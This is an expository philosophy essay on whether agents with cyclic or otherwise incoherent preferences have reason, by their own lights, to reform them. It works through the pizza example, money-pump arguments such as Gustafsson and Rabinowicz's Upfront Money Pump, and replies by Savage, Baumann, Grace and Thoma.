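# Whether agents with incoherent preferences have reason, by their own lights, to reform them

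## Incoherent preferences and the question of self-correction

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. Most of the theory assumes that the agent's preferences fit together in certain ways. For instance, someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water should also prefer tea to water. Preferences that violate such a condition are incoherent. The case philosophers discuss most is the preference cycle, a chain of preferences that returns to its start.

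Philosophers and economists usually call an agent with such a cycle irrational, and Gustafsson (2022) defends this verdict at length in *Money-Pump Arguments*. It is less clear that the agent itself has a reason to reform its preferences, because it has only its own attitudes to judge by, and those include the same preferences.

A common example concerns pizza. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, and Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, both use it. A diner prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. With A for onion, B for pineapple and C for mushroom, her preferences are

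A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A.

### Definitions

The sign ≻ stands for strict preference, so A ≻ B means that the diner ranks onion above pineapple and would take the onion slice if only those two were on offer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) reports that scholars disagree over whether a preference is a state of mind or only a pattern in someone's choices. Either view fits the diner, because her choices match her ranking.

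Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, explained preference through choice in roughly this way, but noted that a person who is indifferent between two options still has to pick one, so her choice alone doesn't show that she prefers it. He suggested adding a very small bonus to one of the options. If she was indifferent, she will now choose that one. This test also helps to distinguish indifference from a preferential gap, where the agent cannot compare the options at all. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, for example, someone who can't compare an apple with an orange may be just as undecided after a penny is added to the apple.

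If X ≽ Y means that the agent likes X at least as much as Y, the definitions are:

- Strict preference (X ≻ Y): X ≽ Y, but not Y ≽ X.
- Indifference (X ~ Y): both X ≽ Y and Y ≽ X.
- Preferential gap: neither X ≽ Y nor Y ≽ X.
- Completeness: for every pair, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X, so there are no gaps.
- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- Acyclicity: no chain of strict preferences returns to its start.

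Since X ≻ Y rules out Y ≻ X by definition, a cycle needs at least three members. Acyclicity is weaker than transitivity. If the diner were indifferent between onion and mushroom but kept her other two preferences, she would violate transitivity without having a cycle of strict preferences. Her actual preferences are complete but violate both transitivity and acyclicity.

Decision theorists like to represent preferences by numbers, called utilities, with u(X) > u(Y) whenever X ≻ Y. No numbers can represent the pizza cycle:

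No utility function u can represent the preferences of an agent who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The first two preferences require u(A) > u(B) > u(C), and so u(A) > u(C), but the third requires u(C) > u(A).

The diner therefore cannot follow the instruction to choose the best option when all three slices are on the counter, because for each slice there is another she prefers.

Three further kinds of incoherence matter later. First, an agent may have two exchange rates for the same good. For example, it may be indifferent between an apple and one dollar, and also between an apple and two dollars, though it prefers two dollars to one. Second, Allais-type choices, named after the economist Maurice Allais, involve risk. Many people prefer $500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing, but prefer a 10% chance of $2,500,000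 to an 11% chance of $500,000. This pair of choices violates independence, the condition that what two gambles have in common should not affect which one the agent prefers. Third, preferences can shift with time. A person may prefer one apple today to two tomorrow, but prefer two apples in 51 days to one in 50. If her impatience stays the same, she will change her mind on the fiftieth day.

### How cycles arise in sensible people

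A person can have cyclic preferences without being confused. Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three. When he can't taste a difference, he prefers less sugar, to keep his intake down. But he can taste the difference between one lump and three, and he prefers three because he has a sweet tooth. So he prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

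The oldest money-pump example, from 1955, has the same structure. A university offers someone a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 or an assistant professorship at $6,000. He prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, since each step up in rank costs him only $500. But he prefers assistant to full, because the $1,000 difference matters more to him than the title.

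The pizza example comes without a story, but one is easy to supply. Suppose the diner cares about taste, lightness and price, and ranks the toppings like this:

| Concern | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste | onion | pineapple | mushroom |
| Lightness | pineapple | mushroom | onion |
| Price | mushroom | onion | pineapple |

Suppose also that she prefers whichever of two slices is better on at least two counts. Onion beats pineapple on taste and price, pineapple beats mushroom on taste and lightness, and mushroom beats onion on lightness and price. Her overall preferences form a cycle, although none of the three rankings contains one. The Marquis de Condorcet found in the eighteenth century that majority voting can produce the same pattern, with three voters in place of the three concerns.

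In each of these stories, the person compares different pairs of options on different grounds. None of the people has a false belief about sugar, salaries or pizza, so better information would not remove the cycle in their preferences.

### Irrational, worse off, or with a reason to change

The diner's case raises three questions that are easily confused: whether she is irrational, whether she is worse off, and whether she has a reason, one she could recognise herself, to change her preferences.

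She is usually called irrational because a trader could lead her through a series of swaps, each of which she welcomes, and leave her paying for a slice she could have kept for free. Levy argues in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* that this vulnerability is only a symptom. For Levy, the defect is that an agent with cyclic preferences can't make any choice it will be satisfied with, even if no trader ever turns up.

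Whether the diner is worse off depends on what happens to her. *Money-Pump Arguments* says explicitly that its case against cyclic preferences does not aim to show that they are likely to have bad effects, or that acyclic preferences are useful. The case needs only the possibility of exploitation. If the diner only ever chooses between two toppings at a time, and nobody offers her a series of swaps, she might keep her cyclic preferences for life and lose nothing. Her neighbour, whose preferences are coherent, might do badly because his favourite topping makes him ill.

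Neither answer settles whether she has a reason to change. She may not accept the theory that implies she is irrational. She also agreed to every swap that led to the loss, so it is debatable whether the loss is bad by her own standards.

Some writers give this gap little attention. Omohundro (2008), writing about AI systems that can modify themselves, titles a section with the claim that AIs will want to be rational. Self-Aware Systems' *The Basic AI Drives* (2009), a talk by the same author, does at least tie exploitation to the system's own standpoint by saying that a system is exploitable if it can lose resources with no compensating benefit "according to its own values". But showing that an agent is exploitable, whether it is an AI or a person, does not show that it will reform. *AI prediction case study 5* makes this objection to Omohundro, noting that the theorem behind the argument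 does not directly imply that an AI will be driven to become rational.

### Three readings of "by its own lights"

Whether an agent has reason, by its own lights, to reform incoherent preferences depends on which of its attitudes we use as the standard. There are at least three candidates, and they can lead to different answers about the same preference cycle.

One possibility is that the diner's own lights are just her pairwise preferences: onion over pineapple, pineapple over mushroom, and mushroom over onion. None of these counts against another, since each concerns a different pair. She could also have a preference between keeping her cycle and replacing it with some orderly ranking, but her views about pizza don't determine which she would prefer.

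Another is the set of principles the agent accepts. Savage is the clearest example, because he reported on himself. He wanted his postulates mainly "to police my own decisions for consistency". When someone pointed out that he had preferred f to g, g to h and h to f, he felt uncomfortable in much the way he did about contradictory beliefs. He found it easy to reverse one of the three preferences, and once he looked at them side by side, at least one no longer seemed to him to be a preference at all.

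Savage treated his own Allais-type choices in the same way. At first he chose as most people do. He then pictured both choices as lotteries with a hundred tickets. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble he takes, $500,000 in the first choice and nothing in the second, so he could ignore them. On tickets 1 to 11, both choices are between $500,000 outright and ten chances in eleven of $2,500,000. He preferred the outright $500,000, so he reversed his second choice to match the first and wrote that he had corrected an error.

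This gives an agent a reason to change, but only if it holds the principle. Savage did not see how he could really refute someone who preferred to follow his own taste when it went against the postulates. He also thought that a person who still has the conflicting preferences after thorough deliberation must abandon or modify the principle. So even for someone who starts out accepting the principle, the conflict alone does not determine whether to revise the preferences or the principle.

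The remaining candidate is the set of concerns the preferences are meant to express, such as taste, lightness and price. Philosophers call a ranking on one such aspect a partial preference, and the overall ranking a total preference. Many hold that the partial preferences determine the total one. If they do, the agent can check its overall ranking against them and may find a mistake. But the total preference may be incoherent even when each partial preference is coherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a proof by Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause that no rule for combining partial preferences meets four plausible-looking conditions and also yields a complete and transitive ranking. Some philosophers, including Robert Nozick, think that reasons have no fixed weights until the agent decides. On that view, the agent may have nothing definite to check its ranking against.

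Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, uses concerns of this kind to defend a cycle. Fred is choosing between a slice of pizza for $2, spaghetti for $4, and saltimbocca, a veal dish, for $6. He prefers each dish to the one $2 cheaper, because it tastes much better and $2 hardly counts for him. He also prefers the pizza to the saltimbocca, because $4 does count. Baumann assigns each step up a gain of 0.3 in taste and a loss of 0.001 in money, for a net gain of 0.299. Going from the saltimbocca back to the pizza loses 0.6 in taste and gains 0.799 in money, for a net gain of 0.199. Every move around the cycle is therefore an improvement, and Baumann concludes that Fred is not irrational and could not do better. By contrast, Baumann calls Kurt irrational for having cyclic preferences over a banana, an apple and a peach when only taste counts for him.

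Fred's defence is vulnerable to the objection that it only moves the incoherence from the meals to his attitude to money. Two differences of $2 count for 0.001 each, but the $4 difference they add up to counts for 0.799. Baumann would reply that the value of a price difference need not add up in that way, and that to insist that it must is to assume what a critic has to prove. Even if Baumann is wrong about rationality, Fred's case shows that a preference cycle can match an agent's concerns exactly.

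The same thing can happen to the pizza diner. If she accepts transitivity as a principle, she has something to correct, but her pairwise preferences don't determine which one to change. Her concerns count against changing any of them. Each preference in the cycle is supported by two of her three concerns, so reversing it would leave her preferring a slice that is worse on two counts out of three. This changes if the size of the differences matters to her. Suppose the mushroom slice is only a penny cheaper and slightly lighter than the onion, but tastes far worse. Then her preference for mushroom over onion is a mistake by her own concerns, and she has a reason to reverse that preference in particular.

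### What a self-correction has to contain

A cycle can also disappear by accident, as it might if the diner stopped liking mushrooms. The change counts as self-correction only if she can detect the fault, has a standard by which removing it is an improvement, chooses among the possible reforms, and has a way to carry out the one she chooses.

Even detecting the fault takes some work, because it lies in how her three preferences combine. She has to consider them together and be sure that she holds them all at the same time and has not just changed her mind.

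The standard could come from any of the three readings, and it has to do more than show that something is wrong. There are six strict orderings of three toppings. Three of them differ from the diner's present preferences in one pair only:

- A ≻ B ≻ C, if she reverses mushroom over onion;
- B ≻ C ≻ A, if she reverses onion over pineapple;
- C ≻ A ≻ B, if she reverses pineapple over mushroom.

The other three orderings each reverse two pairs. A rule to change as little as possible therefore leaves her with three candidates, each ranking a different topping first. All three are transitive, so requiring transitivity does not narrow the choice further.

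An agent who decides to reform her preferences then has to change them. Savage found this easy, at least in his own case. The philosopher Elijah Millgram doubts that people can adopt preferences at will. He imagines a car salesman who makes himself prefer the useless extras his company sells so that he will be better at his job. When he loses the job, the dealer offers him a car with all of the extras fitted. The salesman remembers how he acquired the preference and does not act on it.

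## How a preference cycle leads to a sure loss

The best-known argument that the diner has something to correct is the money pump, a series of offers that leads an agent, acting on its preferences, to pay for something it could have kept for free. The argument seems to suit an agent judging by its own lights because it starts from trades the agent makes willingly.

### The standard money pump

*Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes 1955) describes a Mr. S., who is offered three academic posts. He prefers full professor to associate, associate to assistant, and assistant to full. His department head, who knows this, lets him exchange the assistant post for the associate one for $25, and then the associate post for the full professorship for another $25. Because Mr. S. prefers being an assistant professor to being a full professor, the department head offers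 to switch him back for a further payment. If Mr. S. accepts, he has the post he started with and has lost the money from all three payments.

Davidson and colleagues used the story only to illustrate another point. They held that a rational choice picks an option to which the agent prefers no other, and Mr. S. has no such option. Later writers argued from the loss itself and simplified the story, since a single payment is enough.

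Suppose the diner has the onion slice, A. Let A-minus be the same slice with a penny gone from her purse. She likes onion enough to pay a penny to have it instead of pineapple, so her preferences are

A ≻ A-minus ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A.

She also prefers C to A-minus, since she prefers mushroom even to an onion slice that costs her nothing. A trader now makes three offers:

1. He offers mushroom for her onion. She prefers C to A, so she accepts.
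2. He offers pineapple for the mushroom. She prefers B to C, so she accepts.
3. He offers the onion slice back for the pineapple and a penny. She prefers A-minus to B, so she accepts.

She ends with the slice she began with and a penny less. Had she refused the first offer, she would have kept both.

### How looking ahead stops the pump

The diner treated each offer as if it were the last. If she didn't know what was coming, her loss may show only that the trader knew more than she did, and anyone can lose that way. Rabinowicz therefore argues in *Money Pump with Foresight* that a convincing argument must show that the agent does badly "by his own lights", given the information he has. So the trader has to announce the whole series of offers in advance.

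Once he does, she can use backward induction, working out what she would choose at the last offer and reasoning back from there to the first. At the third offer, she would take A-minus over B. Accepting pineapple (B) at the second offer would therefore leave her with A-minus, while refusing would leave her with mushroom (C). She prefers C to A-minus, so she would refuse. At the first offer, then, accepting leads to C and refusing leaves her with A, so she accepts. She then refuses the second offer and eats the mushroom slice without having paid anything.

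This escape also works with more than three options. Rabinowicz shows that if a refusal always ends the trading, an agent who reasons this way never ends up with something she ranks below what she started with. She correctly predicts where the first trade will lead, so she makes it only if she prefers that result to keeping what she has.

In 1997 Rabinowicz found a pump that does work against her. The trader still makes three offers, but if she refuses one, he repeats it in the next round. What she ends up with therefore depends only on how many offers she accepts: A for none, C for one, B for two, A-minus for three. Each extra trade takes her to something she prefers. In the last round she would accept whatever he offers, and knowing this, she would accept in the second round too. If she accepts the first offer, then, she will make three trades and end up with A-minus, and if she refuses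 it, she will make two and end up with B. She prefers A-minus, so she accepts, and after three trades she has the A she started with, less what she paid.

This reasoning requires the diner to trust that she would be rational after an irrational move, but she might instead expect to blunder again. Gustafsson gives an example in which she expects to end up with C if she accepts the first offer, because of later mistakes, and with B if she refuses, so she should refuse. Assuming that she starts out rational does not rule out the predicted mistakes, because they would all come after an irrational acceptance.

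### The Upfront Money Pump

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, removed this weakness by reversing the order of the offers and ending the trading when the diner accepts an offer, not when she refuses one. The diner again starts with the onion slice, and she knows the trader's whole plan in advance. He first offers her A-minus, which means she pays a penny, keeps her slice and gets no more offers. If she refuses, he offers pineapple for the onion. If she refuses again, he offers mushroom for the onion and then leaves whether or not she accepts.

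The table starts with the last offer, as her reasoning does.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses | What she would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third: mushroom | C | A | accept, since C ≻ A |
| Second: pineapple | B | C, because she would accept the third offer | accept, since B ≻ C |
| First: pay a penny | A-minus | B, because she would accept the second offer | accept, since A-minus ≻ B |

So she pays a penny at once to keep the onion slice she already has. She could keep it for free by refusing three times, but she knows that she would accept the mushroom if she got that far. Because she prefers pineapple to mushroom, she also knows that she would trade her onion slice for the pineapple at her next choice. She pays the penny to prevent that trade.

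Every move that backward induction recommends here ends the trading, which allows a safer proof. It assumes only that she stays rational, and trusts herself to be rational, at points she can reach without an irrational choice. Suppose that refusing the first offer were rational. She would then still be rational at the second offer. If refusing that offer were rational too, she would still be rational at the third and would take the mushroom. But she would foresee this at the second offer, and she prefers pineapple to mushroom, so refusing the second offer would not be rational and she would take the pineapple. She would foresee that at the first offer, where she prefers to pay the penny. So refusing the first offer is not rational, which contradicts the supposition.

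The loss can be much larger than a penny. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz describe a longer series of offers that starts with the onion slice at $1,000,000.02, then pineapple at a cent less, mushroom at a cent less again, and so on down to nothing. If each of her preferences holds despite a one-cent difference in price, however much the slices cost, the same reasoning leads her to accept the first offer. The extension is vivid but adds little to the argument, because a preference for onion over pineapple that holds at a million dollars is much stranger than one that holds at a penny. Gustafsson considers a payment of any size enough for the argument.

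Dougherty's *A Deluxe Money Pump* describes another design, which doesn't rely on backward induction. Jones owns a pint each of vanilla, strawberry and chocolate ice cream. She prefers strawberry to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate. For a small charge, a trader offers to swap her vanilla for strawberry, then strawberry for chocolate, then chocolate for vanilla. She prefers to accept each offer, whatever she does about the other two. After three swaps she has the same three pints and less money. This works only for goods that come in units, and only if her preference for one more pint of a flavour doesn't depend on what she already owns. Dougherty concedes that it fails against someone whose preferences form a cycle over single pints but not once she owns two. It also requires that accepting one offer doesn't affect how she responds to the next. The Upfront Money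 Pump needs none of these conditions.

### The premises

Gustafsson sets out what the argument requires beyond the preference cycle itself. Four of the premises do most of the work.

- A preference survives a small enough fee. If the diner prefers X to Y, there is some slightly worse version of X that she still prefers to Y. Without this there might be no A-minus, and she could escape by preferring never to pay for anything. The fee need not be money, but it has to be something she cares about. Gustafsson sees nothing irrational in losing money that one doesn't mind losing.
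- Only options that are still reachable matter. When the trader offers mushroom, she compares it with the onion in her hand and ignores the offers she has refused. This is what lets her predict her later choices from her preferences alone. An agent who could be resolute, and stick to a plan against her later preferences, would reject this premise.
- It is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for free. This makes the payment a sign of irrationality and not just an expense.
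- Rationality does not depend on luck. If a set of preferences would force an agent to break a requirement of rationality in some possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation. This extends the verdict from a diner who meets the trader to one who never will.

Gustafsson also assumes the limited form of backward induction used in the proof, and that the series of offers is possible. The second assumption can fail if some of the options could never be offered in the required order.

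The premises conflict at the first offer. The diner is required to pay, given her preferences and what she foresees, but the ban on paying for what she could keep requires her not to. She breaks a requirement whichever she does, and only the cycle is left to blame. Gustafsson therefore criticises the structure of her preferences rather than her decision to pay, which he thinks looks rational given those preferences.

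The philosopher Johanna Thoma has objected that the two halves of a related argument, about independence, rest on different standards. One standard is what the agent prefers at each moment, and the other is what she preferred among the options open to her at the start. Gustafsson replies that we can accept both, since they never conflict for an agent whose preferences satisfy expected utility theory, the standard theory of coherent preference under risk. That reply is reasonable if the issue is what rationality requires, but it is less help to the diner, who may judge herself by what she prefers at each moment and see no reason to accept the other standard.

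### Rare traders and a single choice

Hardly anyone meets a trader like this. The philosopher David Lewis said the same of Dutch books, sets of bets that guarantee a loss to someone whose probabilities are incoherent. In a passage Levy quotes, Lewis says that "there aren't so many sneaky Dutchmen around" and that one can refuse to do business with them. Lewis thinks the bets matter because they show that the person holds contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction. Gustafsson uses the premise about luck to answer the objection that such traders are rare. A diner who is safe only because no trader has found her has the same preferences as one who has just paid.

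Gustafsson has also proposed a synchronic version of the argument, in which all the offers come at once and there is no trader to outwit. The diner must take one of the three slices on the counter, and none of them is best by her preferences. Neither foresight nor a plan can help her, because she makes only one choice. Davidson and colleagues made a similar argument before they brought in the department head. This version also fits the idea, which Levy sets out in order to criticise, that exploitation is only a symptom of being unable to choose satisfactorily.

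Levy objects that someone's preferences between pairs of options need not settle what they prefer among three. In an example he borrows from John Broome, Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, mountaineering to staying at home, and staying at home to visiting Rome. He prefers mountaineering to staying at home because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when the alternative is the mountains. With all three on offer, he can happily go to Rome, which he sees as cultured and not cowardly. Levy grants that staying at home may really be two different options for Maurice, depending on what he turns down, in which case his preferences contain no cycle. But he argues that even someone who draws no such distinction between pairs may see an option differently when all three are available.

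Piper (2014), in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, rejects the synchronic version for another reason. If choices are what reveal preferences, a single choice from three options reveals only which one the agent likes best, and a cycle can appear only over several choices. Piper attributes this view of preference to Davidson and colleagues, but they thought it more plausible to treat preferences as lasting dispositions for which choices are evidence. On their view, the diner can already have cyclic preferences when she reaches the counter, so Piper's objection fails, though Levy's does not.

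Rabinowicz calls a cycle vicious if no option in it is worth choosing when all are available, and benign if at least one is. The diner's cycle looks benign when she cares about taste, lightness and price and considers only how the slices rank on each. Each slice is best on one concern, second on another and worst on the third, so she could reasonably regard the three as equally worth choosing and pick any of them. The synchronic argument then poses no problem for her. The Upfront Money Pump still does, because each of its offers amounts to a choice between two outcomes, which she makes by her pairwise preferences. She ends up with A-minus, which she would never pick if the onion slice were also available at no charge.

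### From irrationality to a reason to change

Suppose Gustafsson is right that the diner's preferences are irrational. To infer that she has a reason to change them, we must add that irrationality in someone's preferences gives her a reason to remove it. To conclude that she should change them, we must also compare changing them with her other options. The money pump provides neither the premise nor the comparison, partly because of how its designers set it up.

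Money-pump arguments assume that the agent's preferences stay the same from the first offer to the last. Dougherty defends this assumption by arguing that we should consider agents who keep such preferences, since the question is whether the preferences are rationally permissible. Davidson and colleagues would have reconsidered their verdict on Mr. S. if he had changed his mind between choices. Several critics, including Robert Nozick, object that agents must be allowed to revise their preferences. Gustafsson agrees that revising them is not irrational, but thinks this is beside the point because if an agent has to give up her cyclic preferences to avoid the loss, that only confirms that something was wrong with them.

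This is a good defence of the claim that the diner is irrational. But it means that she never has the option of reforming her preferences. She chooses only between slices of pizza and a penny, so we don't learn whether she would rather have different preferences.

Gustafsson does consider adding the option to change one's preferences at the first offer. He argues that this is a further choice, which belongs in the description of the problem and may have drawbacks of its own. If they are serious enough, changing her preferences would be irrational for the agent, and she faces the original pump again. Gustafsson uses this argument to answer the objection that an agent could avoid the pump by changing her preferences. It also shows that an agent who knows she is irrational can still do better, by her own ranking, to pay than to reform. If giving up her preference for mushroom over onion would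 bother the diner more than losing a penny, she should pay the penny.

The rarity of traders affects how much she gains by changing her preferences, although, if Gustafsson's premise about luck is correct, it does not affect whether they are irrational. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of meeting the trader, her expected loss from the basic pump is a thousandth of a cent. With a one-in-a-million chance of meeting the trader in the million-dollar version, it is about a dollar. Almost any inconvenience in reforming would outweigh the first loss, and a modest one would outweigh the second.

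The pump also doesn't single out any particular reform. Reversing any one of the three preferences stops it, so that she pays nothing, but she eats a different slice depending on which one she reverses. If she comes to prefer onion to mushroom, she refuses every offer and keeps the onion. If she comes to prefer mushroom to pineapple, she waits for the third offer and gets the mushroom. If she comes to prefer pineapple to onion by more than a penny's worth, she takes the pineapple at the second offer.

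Rabinowicz did much to show that foresight doesn't protect an agent with a preference cycle, but he doubts that being exploitable makes the preferences irrational. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz leave the question open in their joint paper. In his own paper, Rabinowicz argues that we should judge an attitude by its grounds as well as its consequences. He compares the cycle with the case of someone who has reason to expect that brainwashing will make her unduly sceptical about some claim. She is right not to defer now to her future opinion, even though a bookmaker can exploit the mismatch with a series of bets that guarantees her a loss. She would be making a mistake if she changed her present beliefs to match her future ones just to avoid that loss.

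The comparison is imperfect because the brainwashed person disagrees with her later self, while the diner's preferences stay the same and she has only herself to coordinate with. But the point about grounds applies directly to the diner, because reversing one of her preferences would go against two of her three concerns, even though it would save her the penny.

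## Whether the loss is bad from the agent's own standpoint

The money pump leaves the diner with the onion slice she started with and a penny less, which most people would call a loss. She could reply that the penny paid for a series of improvements, since she preferred the result of every swap to what she held before it.

Katja Grace (2021) argued in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that AI systems with incoherent preferences have an incentive to become more coherent. She added in a note that she was taking this for granted, and that it wasn't clear to her that an incoherent creature should want to reform "by its own lights". She took up the question directly in another post that year, using the pizza example.

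### Grace's challenge

Grace accepts that losing money for nothing is bad for anyone with a coherent utility function. The diner doesn't have one, and her preferences give two answers about the penny. If she compares the two outcomes directly, A is better than A-minus. If she follows her swaps one at a time, each was an improvement, so A-minus comes out better than A. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz include both answers in one line when they set out the standard money pump:

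C ≻ A-minus ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A ≻ A-minus.

The first three links, from A-minus through B and C to A, are the diner's three swaps in reverse order. The last link is her direct comparison of A with A-minus. Grace asks why the diner should reform because of the direct comparison and ignore the swaps, since the diner lost the penny only because she thought each trade was a good one.

Grace then argues that an incoherent agent may have no stable view of what counts as a loss. Take again the agent that values an apple at both $1 and $2. It can make these exchanges without minding any of them:

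| Exchange | What the agent holds afterwards |
|---|---|
| None yet | one apple |
| Sells the apple for $2 | $2 |
| Buys an apple for $1 | one apple and $1 |
| Buys another apple for $1 | two apples |

If the agent is indifferent at every step, one apple is as good as two. Another round turns the two apples into four, and the same exchanges in reverse turn them back into one. With credit, an agent that starts with a dollar can buy an apple for $2, which leaves it a dollar in debt, and then sell the apple for $1 to clear the debt. It ends with nothing, so having a dollar is no better than having nothing.

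The inconsistency extends to other goods through their prices. If the agent values a loaf of bread at $2, the loaf is worth both one apple and two apples to the agent. If the agent can compare everything else it cares about with apples or dollars, it is implicitly indifferent between all outcomes. Grace compares this with a contradiction in classical logic, where someone who accepts both "it is raining" and "it is not raining" can derive any statement, including that pigs fly.

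The agent could likewise conclude both that it would be better to become more coherent and that it would be better to become less coherent. Grace doesn't think people are like this. Slightly incoherent people don't seem to regard everything as equally good, and they seem to her to become more coherent with time. But she wanted an argument that would explain why and would also apply to minds unlike ours.

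### Whether the agent accepts transitivity

Grace's argument relies on transitivity whenever it joins two exchanges. An apple is as good as $2, and $2 is as good as two apples, but without transitivity it doesn't follow that one apple is as good as two. The argument therefore has a problem whether or not the agent accepts transitivity.

Suppose the diner rejects the principle that would let her combine the improvements from her swaps into an overall improvement. She can then no longer infer from the swaps that A-minus is better than A. Her only preference between the two is the direct one, and by that preference she has ended up with something worse. The improvements can't make up for this, because she no longer accepts the principle that would combine them. Baumann's numbers for Fred, who has cyclic preferences over pizza, spaghetti and saltimbocca, show the problem with combining gains.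 Each move around Fred's cycle is a net gain, and the three gains sum to 0.797. If they added up, Fred would be 0.797 better off after a full circle, even though he would have the same pizza at the same price.

A diner who rejects transitivity can still recognise the loss, but she doesn't yet have a reason to blame her preferences for it. Her preference for A over A-minus doesn't contradict the preferences in her cycle, which concern other pairs. The problem might instead be how she acts on her preferences.

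*Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) raises this objection to both kinds of argument. Suppose someone believes that a car is two years old and has done 200,000 miles. The car's age is a reason to pay £5,000 for it, and its mileage is a reason to sell it for £500. A person who acted on each belief separately would lose £4,500 for certain, but holding the two beliefs is not irrational. To avoid the loss, the person only has to consider both beliefs before buying.

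In the same way, the diner could consider all her preferences before she starts swapping, including her preference for A over A-minus. The comparison is imperfect because the facts about the car together suggest a single price, while the diner's preferences don't yield a ranking of the three slices. But she doesn't need a ranking to see that she would pay a penny for the slice she already has.

Now suppose she accepts transitivity. Then she can infer from her swaps that A-minus is better than A, and Grace's challenge has some force. But transitivity also rules out her cycle. She can't use it to defend the loss and then ignore it when judging the preferences that led to the loss. So by a standard she herself accepts, something is wrong with her preferences.

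An agent might try to avoid this by using transitivity only to derive new preferences, never to test the ones it has. If the apple trader did this consistently, and gave up its preference for two dollars over one, it would end up indifferent between everything. That state is coherent, because a utility function that assigns the same number to every outcome represents it. An agent in that state would have no reason to mind the loss or to change. Grace mentions it as a possible result of reform but expects few creatures to end up there. The apple trader is not in that state as long as it still prefers two dollars to one. It is committed to both strictly preferring two dollars to one and being indifferent between them, which are incompatible by definition.

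This standard doesn't determine which preference she should change, or whether she should give up the principle instead, as Savage allowed. We would need a separate argument to show that breaking a principle she accepts gives her a reason to change anything.

Most people probably accept transitivity only in part. They reason along short chains of preferences but stop when they reach a conclusion as odd as one apple being as good as two. This may be why Grace finds that slightly incoherent people don't regard everything as equally good.

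### Comparing now with three steps ago

A commenter on LessWrong replied to Grace with an example based loosely on one in Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. A prize winner can choose five lovely plates, those five plus ten ugly ones, or five plates that are just OK. Many people might prefer the set of fifteen to the five lovely plates, because they can keep the ugly ones as spares. But they might prefer the OK plates to the set of fifteen, because the average quality is higher, and they prefer the lovely plates to the OK ones for the same reason. The commenter didn't know of anyone who had run this exact experiment.

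Another reader, Yaakov T, asked whether people who care about average quality would also prefer the five lovely plates to the set of fifteen. Steve Byrnes answered that, if the lovely plates are identical in both sets, people may notice that they can split up the larger set and use the ugly plates for something else, but that this is less obvious when they compare the larger set with the OK plates. So he expected at least some people to prefer the larger set to the lovely plates but the OK plates to the larger set.

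Suppose someone has this cycle of preferences and a trader charges 25 cents for each swap. After three swaps, they have the same five plates they started with and 75 cents less. The commenter expected the person to notice this quickly by comparing what they have now with what they had before the swaps.

This is the diner's direct comparison of A with A-minus, and it answers Grace well as long as the person doesn't value the swapping itself. Grace's example is someone who pays to go to Paris and then pays to come home. The traveller ends up where they started with less money, but nobody has exploited them, because they wanted to spend some time in Paris. Similarly, a diner who enjoyed making the waiter change her order could say she spent her penny on something she wanted.

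The commenter also suggested that people naturally want to reduce conflicts among their preferences, because this lets them better satisfy all of those preferences at once. That is plausible for the habit of noticing a circle and stopping, which lets a diner keep both her onion slice and her penny. It is less plausible for changing the preferences themselves. If she reverses her preference for mushroom over onion, she will take onion, which she currently ranks lower, whenever only those two are on offer.

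Grace suspected that incoherence might stay within one region of an agent's preferences, and another commenter suggested how. An agent may hold some values sacred and refuse to trade them for ordinary goods, or trade in one direction only. Incoherence in one set of values then doesn't have to spread to the other.

The pizza cycle doesn't spread to the diner's other preferences, for a simpler reason. Suppose she prefers all three slices to a dry cracker. By transitivity, she could infer both that onion is better than mushroom and that mushroom is better than onion, but never that the cracker is better than a slice. She loses money only as long as she is willing to keep paying to go round the cycle again. The apple trader's incoherence spreads much further because one of its two conflicting exchange rates would have to be wrong for every apple and every dollar, and the trader can exchange dollars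 for almost anything.

If only some of an agent's preferences are incoherent, she can still judge sensibly whether to reform them. The diner may have coherent preferences about her time, her money and arguing with waiters. She can use these to decide whether revising her preferences about pizza is worth the trouble.

### Preferences that misrepresent what the agent cares about

These replies rely on Grace's preference for A over A-minus. She could ask why it deserves more weight than the three preferences that led her into the trades.

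Thoma (2024) argues in *Preferences: What We Can and Can't Do with Them* that a preference between options can be mistaken on subjective grounds, because it can misrepresent what the agent truly cares about. Someone who faces a difficult choice usually asks first which features count for and against each option, such as less pain or more money, and forms a preference only near the end of their deliberation. They can make a mistake in that last step, and Thoma thinks they should then be guided by their attitudes to those features rather than by the mistaken preference.

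Thoma applies this to an agent who prefers A-minus to A, where A-minus is the same as A but with less money. If her preferences were the final standard, she would be right to choose A-minus. Thoma thinks this is clearly the wrong result. The agent cares about the money and gets nothing in return for losing it, so her preference is a mistake and it is irrational for her to let a trader money-pump her.

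This lets the diner answer Grace without counting how many of her own preferences support each side. Even if her swaps persuade her that A-minus is better than A, her concerns don't support that conclusion, because the slice tastes the same and is just as light, and she has paid more for it.

Thoma also offers what she calls a weak argument from economics. Economists sometimes want to help people whose choices violate the standard conditions of rationality, without imposing other people's goals on them. They try to work out which preferences these people ought to have had by their own lights, and so they treat at least some of the actual preferences as mistakes. This is evidence of how economists think about the problem, but it doesn't show that they are right.

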